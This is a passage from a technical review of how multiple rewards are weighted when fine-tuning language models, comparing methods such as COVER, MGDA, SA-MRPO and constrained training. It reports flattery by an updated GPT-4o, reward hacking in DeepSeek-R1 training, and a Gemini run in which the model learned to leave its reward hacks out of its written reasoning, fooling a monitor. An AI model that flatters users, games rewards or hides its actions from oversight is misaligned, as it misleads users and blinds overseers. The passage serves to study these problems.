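| MBPP | The pass rate falls from the first measurement |
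| XSum | Coverage loses nearly half its value in ten steps and collapses again near step 100 |

Stopping early would have helped in the first two runs. In the other two, the model did best on the objective at risk before training, so stopping early can only limit the decline.

In the GDPO experiments described earlier, by contrast, correctness dipped during the first 100 steps, while the model learned to keep within a length limit, and then recovered. Stopping at step 100 would have left correctness near its lowest point.

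The design of the length reward probably explains part of this difference. The GDPO experiments used a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. Once nearly all answers were within the limit, they nearly all received the same length reward, so correctness had more influence on the update. Lu and Jiang compare each answer's length with a running average, which falls as answers get shorter. If answers average 400 tokens over the first 50 steps and 150 tokens over the next 50, the threshold drops from 400 to 275. An answer of 300 tokens earns the reward at step 50 but not at step 100, so the pressure to shorten answers continues.

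The models differed too. The GDPO runs used reasoning models that already solved many hard problems, while the small Qwen2.5 base model began at 2%. A direct test would train the same model once with a fixed limit and once with a moving one.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Companies rarely publish what happens to each reward when they train an assistant for the public. One exception followed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

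According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update discussed there added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

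This is a plausible case of a new reward reducing an old one's effective weight.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still favor flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. In the earlier example with two possible answers, long enough training makes the higher-scoring answer dominant, however small its lead. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this, and OpenAI tested many adjustments independently before combining them.

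The account doesn't establish that this is what happened. In it, OpenAI doesn't give the weights before or after the update or say what the primary reward measured. It also reports no ablations (runs that leave out one change at a time) and no measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

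It is also unclear whether this was drift in the strict sense. It was if the score on the primary reward fell while the total rose, but that score may have stayed level while sycophancy, which apparently had no reward of its own, got worse.

OpenAI explained more fully why nobody stopped the release. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other offline tests generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so they were a poor check on a model that had learned to please raters. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trials, a decision it later called wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch.

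### DeepSeek-R1's late preference rewards

Developers can also control a reward's influence by choosing when to add it. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes such a schedule in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on training the reasoning model of the same name.

R1 went through two stages of reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps and used the sum

reward = reasoning + general + language

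The reasoning part of the reward comes from rules that check mathematics, code and logic. The general part comes from reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The language part is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language.

The formula is a plain sum, but few of its terms apply to the same answer. A general prompt belongs either to the helpfulness data or to the safety data, and only the matching reward model scores the answer. The number of prompts of each kind therefore acts as a weight, as it does in supervised fine-tuning. However, the developers add the language reward to the score on both reasoning and general prompts.

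DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards and the general prompts only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. It says that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in a reward without doing what the developers want. In one such run, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell.

The schedule adds the preference rewards late, so the model trains on them for less time than on the other objectives. Stopping the whole stage early would also have limited training on these rewards, but it would have shortened the training on mathematics and code too. A drawback of adding the preference rewards late is that the final model comes from the phase in which they were active, so no later phase can undo any harm they do.

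*DeepSeek-R1* does not compare 400 steps with other lengths, so it shows that DeepSeek considered the problem serious enough to plan the training schedule around it, but not that 400 was the right number. The fall in the Codeforces graph is also hard to classify. It is drift if the run still rewarded correct code, but forgetting if the run used only the helpfulness reward, which would have given programming no weight.

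The effect of the language reward is easier to isolate, because DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages in its reasoning more and more as training went on. With it, language use stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read.

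### Properties without a reward

Language consistency is an example of a property that gets worse because no reward covers it, which is closer to forgetting than to drift. R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, with equal weights. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

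The alignment tax is an older case of the same kind. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a reward model of human preferences. People preferred its answers, but its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which the reward did not include.

OpenAI's remedy was to give the lost abilities a weight. At each update, it added the gradient for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which changes the quantity to maximise to

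reward − β · KL + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text)

This reduced the losses on all the affected tests and eliminated some of those losses entirely, with little effect on preference scores. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well. Even a very large β didn't restore all the scores, and it lowered the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't require.

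The nominal weight γ was 27.8, which is a poor guide to its effective weight.

A property can also have a negative weight without anyone intending it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, but it also lowered the score when the model was open about hacking, so a model could reduce the penalty by leaving the hack out of its reasoning.

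Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

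In a similar run with no visible reasoning to penalize, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in such talk in the other run. The quoted passage doesn't cover whether hacking also increased in the run without visible reasoning, so the 26% rise may have another cause. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

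## Methods that limit drift and what they cost

A developer who wants to limit drift can choose the direction of each step more carefully, adjust the weights during training, replace weights with limits, or train a separate model for each objective. Conditioned rewards, per-task stopping and mSFT instead change the rewards or the data. Each method protects one objective but does some harm to the others, and none has yet reliably prevented drift in language models.

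### A direction that helps every objective

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, recalculates the weights at every step so that no loss rises. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, describe its rule. It moves the parameters in the direction

d = −(λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ)

where the weights λ are non-negative, sum to 1 and make d as short as possible. The shortest weighted average has a useful property. A small step of size η along it lowers every loss by at least η|d|². If no direction lowers every loss, d is zero and training stops.

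In the earlier example of two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5, MGDA weights them equally, and both losses fall by 0.25η. With fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, L₁ falls by 0.85η and L₂ rises by 0.35η. Protecting L₂ therefore reduces L₁'s progress by about 70%.

Limiting drift prevents the most improvement when training starts from a model that is already at its best on one objective. For both pairs of losses in the section on training time, training starts at the minimum of L₂, where g₂ is zero. MGDA can then make d zero by putting all the weight on g₂, so the model never changes and L₁ stays at 0.5. This is plainly a bad result for the compatible pair, because another model brings both losses to zero.

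Real training would not get stuck like this, because a gradient estimated from a small batch of data is never exactly zero. But the noise also undermines the guarantee. A batch in which one objective's gradient happens to be short gives that objective more weight, which biases the direction. Chen and colleagues avoid the bias in their own method, MoDo, by using two independent batches:

λ ← Π(λ − γ(G₁ᵀG₂ + ρI)λ)

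The columns of G₁ and G₂ are the objectives' gradients on the two batches. ρ pulls the weights towards equality, and Π makes them non-negative and makes them sum to 1. The step size γ controls how fast the weights change. They stay fixed at γ = 0, and with a large γ the method is close to MGDA.

In Lu and Jiang's runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell further from its peak with MGDA than with any other method, so MGDA's one-step guarantee gave little protection. MGDA also needs a separate gradient for every objective, so each step takes more compute.

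### Balancing the lengths of the gradients

GradNorm adjusts the weights until the weighted gradients have suitable lengths. The target length for objective i is

Ḡ · rᵢ^α

where Ḡ is the average weighted length. To get rᵢ, GradNorm divides the objective's current loss by its starting loss, then divides the result by the average of this ratio over all objectives. An objective that has made little progress has a high rᵢ and gets a longer gradient. The exponent α sets how strongly progress counts.

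Suppose the first objective's gradient has a length of 4 and its loss has halved, while the second's gradient has a length of 1 and its loss has not changed. With α = 1.5, the value Lu and Jiang used, the second objective's weighted gradient should be 2.8 times as long as the first's, so its nominal weight must be about 11 times as large.

With α = 0, GradNorm makes the weighted gradients equal in length. If there are only two objectives, the one-step inequality then implies that neither loss can rise in a small step, whatever the angle between their gradients. This no longer holds with three objectives, because two of them can together outweigh the third. The protection also weakens at higher values of α. In the example above, the objective that has progressed faster gets worse if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.35.

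Reinforcement fine-tuning poses another problem for GradNorm, because the training loss barely measures progress. In GRPO the advantages in each group average zero, so the loss is close to zero at the start of every update, however good the model is. The loss ratios that GradNorm relies on may then be mostly noise. This would fit the variation between its runs on IFEval, the instruction-following dataset, where the brevity score had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for fixed equal weights.

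### Raising the weight of an objective in trouble

Lu and Jiang designed COVER around their covariance law. At each step, COVER measures the covariance c between an objective's reward and the strength with which the update pushes each answer up or down. It smooths this value over time and compares it with a target c*:

c̄ ← 0.9c̄ + 0.1c

log w ← log w + 0.05 · max(0, c* − c̄)

The weight w rises while the smoothed covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. When the covariance is 0.1 below the target, the weight rises by 0.5% per step, and at that rate it doubles in about 140 steps. COVER needs no separate gradients and adds almost no computation.

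The table shows how the accuracy target affected training on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three seeds. A target of zero leaves the weights equal throughout.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Brevity | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
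| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, COVER closed a little over 40% of the gap between equal weights and training on accuracy alone. Accuracy began to fall after about step 100 instead of step 30. But answers became about 60% longer, and the brevity score fell by 0.10.

The targets that helped were ones the covariance never reached. The covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so with a target of 0.20 or more, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. It therefore acted more like a schedule that steadily raises the weight than a controller that responds to problems. A fixed weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang compared COVER with unequal fixed weights only on IFEval.

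At the default target of 0.15, COVER did no better than equal weights, which casts some doubt on its best result. In the comparison of ten methods, COVER lost only 0.04 from its peak accuracy on this model, while fixed weights lost 0.14, but each method was run only once. On the instruction-tuned version, COVER lost 0.12 and still met the interference test.

The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised accuracy at step 210 from 0.31 to 0.46 and made the results much more consistent between seeds. A target of 0.40, which worked best for the small model, lowered accuracy to 0.16.

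COVER reacts too slowly to stop a sudden decline. On the XSum news summaries, coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps. By then, COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. The share reached 68% by the end of training, but coverage still finished at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights. COVER worked better on the MBPP programs, where the decline was gradual. It reduced the loss in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while brevity dropped from 0.864 to 0.720.

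A low covariance can also mean that an objective has no room left to improve. On the safety dataset, harmlessness started at 0.999, so its covariance was almost zero and COVER kept raising its weight, to about 70% of the total. The high weight did no harm, because a reward that hardly varies has little influence at any weight.

### Shifting weight to what is left to learn

SA-MRPO, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, would treat the same harmlessness reward in the opposite way. It normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the reward approaches its maximum:

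w̃ₖ = wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ

Here sₖ is the average reward in the current batch on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, as in GDPO. With equal weights and γ = 0.75, an objective with an average reward of 0.95 gets 15% of the total weight when the other objective averages 0.50.

The change can reverse the direction in which training moves an answer's probability. Suppose that, with equal weights, an answer's gain on the first objective is 1.5 times its loss on the second. GDPO makes this answer more probable, but at the averages above, SA-MRPO makes it less probable for any γ above 0.18.

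In mathematics training with two model sizes and two sets of rewards, SA-MRPO had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. More of its answers went over the length limit in 10 of the 15, although the share never exceeded 1.7%. Each configuration had only one run. In programming, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but its programs also had more errors on three of the four.

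A second experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, several seeds, and a stricter length reward, which began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. SAW, another method in the comparison, sets the weights according to how much each reward varies relative to its average.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GDPO | SAW | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.3 |
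| AMC23 | 62.6 | 51.4 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
| MATH-500 | 60.0 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Minerva | 18.4 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| Average | 47.8 | 42.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| Tokens per answer | 2,212 | 487 | 855 | 856 |

SA-MRPO was the only one of these methods to raise average accuracy above its starting value, but accuracy on AIME24, the hardest of the four tests, fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, but the drop equals more than six of them. Its problems often need long solutions, which the length reward penalises. Average accuracy over all training problems can also improve while accuracy on the hardest ones falls.

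According to the paper, the method also doesn't protect an objective that the model has already learned. Reducing that objective's weight makes it easier for training on the others to make it worse. With equal weights and gradients of equal length, neither of two objectives can get worse in a small step. In the example with averages of 0.95 and 0.50, the weight ratio falls to 0.18, so the learned objective gets worse if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.18, which corresponds to an angle above about 100 degrees. Its weight grows again as its reward falls, which limits the decline but doesn't prevent it.

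The factor also assumes that the maximum reward is attainable. If a faulty scorer gives zero to 30% of answers at random, the average can't rise above 0.7 and the objective always seems to have room to improve. In single runs with this fault in the length reward, SA-MRPO lost 2 to 3 points of correctness, while GDPO, which uses fixed weights, lost 5.9.

### Rewarding progress as a whole

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two rules. One uses hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the best checkpoints so far dominate. If the latest checkpoint increases the hypervolume by ΔHV, the rule multiplies the total score of every answer in the next step by

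0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

This factor lies between 0.5 and 2. It leaves the balance between the objectives unchanged, so it works more like a step size than a set of weights. In GRPO it should have no effect if the score contains only the weighted rewards, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The small differences from fixed weights in the GRPO runs may therefore be noise. For example, accuracy was 0.850 against 0.832 with one weighting and 0.825 against 0.832 with another.

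The other rule does change the weights. It multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1, where η and μ control the speed and

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)

An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points in a similar direction to the other objectives' gradients. On Qwen3-8B, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

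The rule can reduce the weight of an objective that is drifting. Iᵢ is negative exactly when a step with equal weights would make objective i worse, and if the weights start equal, the rule then reduces that objective's share. In the earlier example, where two gradients each have a cosine of −0.6 with the third, the third objective has an I of −0.2, so it loses weight even though it is already getting worse.

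This may partly explain why the method worked well on Qwen3-8B but brought limited gains on instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently lowered accuracy. In Lu and Jiang's three-seed comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the method's final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for fixed equal weights.

### Limits instead of weights

Weights are an indirect way to protect an objective. A developer who wants L₂ to stay below some limit c can state that directly, by minimising L₁ subject to L₂ ≤ c. The usual algorithm gives L₂ a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates it along with the parameters:

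θ ← θ − η(∇L₁ + λ∇L₂)

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(L₂ − c))

The multiplier grows while L₂ is above the limit and shrinks while L₂ is below it. For a reward, the limit becomes a floor and the sign of the difference changes. *Position* (2025) argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints throughout deep learning, and mentions existing uses, including safety thresholds for language models.

In the conflicting pair from the section on training time, a limit of 0.08 on L₂ leads to x = 0.4, where L₁ is 0.18. The multiplier settles at 1.5, which is equivalent to weights of 0.4 on L₁ and 0.6 on L₂. The developer doesn't need to know these weights in advance.

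A limit can also specify outcomes that no fixed weights reach. On the bulging front from the earlier section, L₁² + L₂² = 1, a weighted sum is lowest only at the two ends. Minimizing L₁ under the limit L₂ ≤ 0.6 gives the point where L₁ is 0.8 and L₂ is 0.6.

The simple update doesn't settle at that point, however. For any given λ, training still heads for one end of the front. If it heads for the end where L₂ is high, the multiplier grows until the model swings to the other end, then shrinks until it swings back. One remedy is to add a penalty on the squared violation:

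(κ/2)(L₂ − c)²

This makes the point stable if κ is above about 2. Degrave and Korshunova recommend one such method, the modified differential method of multipliers from 1988.

Even on a convex front, the limit may not hold during training. If the conflicting pair starts with λ = 0 and the multiplier has the same step size as the parameters, L₂ climbs to 0.32 at about time 2, four times its limit, and is still above 0.1 at time 15. Making the multiplier ten times as fast lowers the peak to 0.20. At much higher speeds, the weight overshoots and the losses oscillate before settling. A constrained run that stops early can therefore end with a loss far above its limit.

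Training with a floor also doesn't reward exceeding it, because the multiplier returns to zero once the objective is safely above the floor, leaving that objective with no weight. If no model can meet the floor, the multiplier keeps growing until the main objective has little effect on training.

On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang made accuracy the main objective and set floors of 0.9 on clarity and brevity, rather than protecting accuracy with a floor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, final accuracy was 0.44, slightly above COVER's 0.42, with the much longer answers already mentioned.

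On IFEval, where the main objective was following instructions, the run had a brevity floor of 0.85 but ended with a brevity score of 0.58. The multiplier may have grown too slowly to enforce the floor. With a step size of 0.01, a shortfall of 0.27 adds only 0.0027 to the multiplier per step, so a weight of 1 takes about 370 steps to build up. These runs don't show how well a floor on accuracy would have worked.

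### Averaging separately trained models

Another approach is to avoid joint training. The developer trains one model per objective from the same starting point and then averages their parameters:

θ = aθ₁ + (1 − a)θ₂

Changing the share a requires no further training, so trying many trade-offs takes little compute. However, the method needs a full training run for each objective.

In the conflicting pair, the two specialists end at x = 1 and x = 0, and their average is x = a, so averaging can produce every point on the front. Averaging does worse in the compatible pair. The specialist for L₁ ends at x = 1 and y = 0, and the one for L₂ never moves, because L₂ starts at its minimum. Their average has L₁ = (1 − a)²/2 and L₂ = a²/2, the same trade-off as in the conflicting pair, whereas joint training would have avoided the trade-off by bringing both losses to zero.

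*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* groups model merging with fixed weighted sums and argues that both miss the bulging parts of a front. This doesn't follow for merging, since an average of parameters doesn't minimise a weighted sum. For example, take

L₁ = 1 − e^(−(x − 1)²) and L₂ = 1 − e^(−(x + 1)²)

The specialists end at x = 1 and x = −1. Their equal average is x = 0, where both losses are 0.63 and no weighted sum of the losses has its minimum.

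Averaging two real networks is not guaranteed to work this well. In the recent experiments by Corrado and colleagues covered above, averaging three specialists either narrowly beat joint training or narrowly lost to it, depending on how the benchmarks were weighted.

Each specialist also has to work reasonably well on its own. Lu and Jiang's model trained only for brevity wrote two-token answers, so averaging it with an accurate model seems unlikely to produce short, correct answers.

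### The case for a well-tuned fixed sum

Kurin and colleagues found that a plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation, matches special multi-task optimisers, which raises the question of whether these optimisers are worth their drawbacks. They also found that MGDA on small batches could fail to minimise the losses properly. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Xin and colleagues found that MGDA and fixed weights had similar training errors and differed mainly on new data.

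Chen and colleagues explain this with a three-way trade-off between optimisation (low error in training), generalisation (a small gap between error on training data and error on new data), and conflict avoidance (steps close to the direction that improves every objective). Longer training reduces the optimisation error, but the bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the number of steps. Changing the weights quickly brings the steps closer to MGDA's direction but increases the optimisation error.

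For non-convex losses and n training examples, their bound on the error on new data shrinks as n^(−1/6) if the method doesn't have to avoid conflict, and as n^(−1/10) if it does. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data in the first case and 1,024 times as much in the second. These are upper limits, so real methods may differ less. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, changing the weights faster increased the error and brought the steps closer to MGDA's direction. The experiment was a weak test of conflict because its three losses all measured the same classification task.

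This theory gives little information about drift because it measures error by the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. That length is zero wherever no direction improves every loss. In the conflicting pair, it is zero at every x from 0 to 1, including points where L₂ is much worse than at the start.

One objection to Kurin and colleagues is that fixed weights can't reach some balanced outcomes, which Hu and colleagues proved for small linear networks. Another is that tuning the weights takes many runs. For example, trying five values for each of two independent weight ratios takes 25. But the special methods also have settings to tune, such as COVER's targets and SA-MRPO's exponent.

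The evidence from language models also supports the special methods less than it first appears to, because most comparisons include only a few fixed weightings. On Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the gradient rule in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reached an accuracy of 0.836 and a clarity of 0.980 with 650 tokens per answer. The three fixed weightings in the same comparison used at least 831 tokens. But in the paper's hypervolume experiment, which kept the learning rate constant, a fixed weighting reached an accuracy of 0.837 and a clarity of 0.970, also with 650 tokens. Changing the learning-rate schedule and a few other settings apparently improved results as much as changing the weights during training.

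In an experiment on IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a run that kept the weights fixed at COVER's averages. COVER followed instructions better (0.714 against 0.676), and they suggest that the timing of its weight changes matters. But the fixed-weight run scored higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), so the two runs may have made different trade-offs.

The study's strongest evidence for adaptive methods comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where only the run with fixed equal weights showed interference. That run's accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak, compared with 0.04 for COVER's. On the two Qwen2.5 models, nearly all runs met the interference test, so neither fixed nor adaptive weighting solved the problem there.
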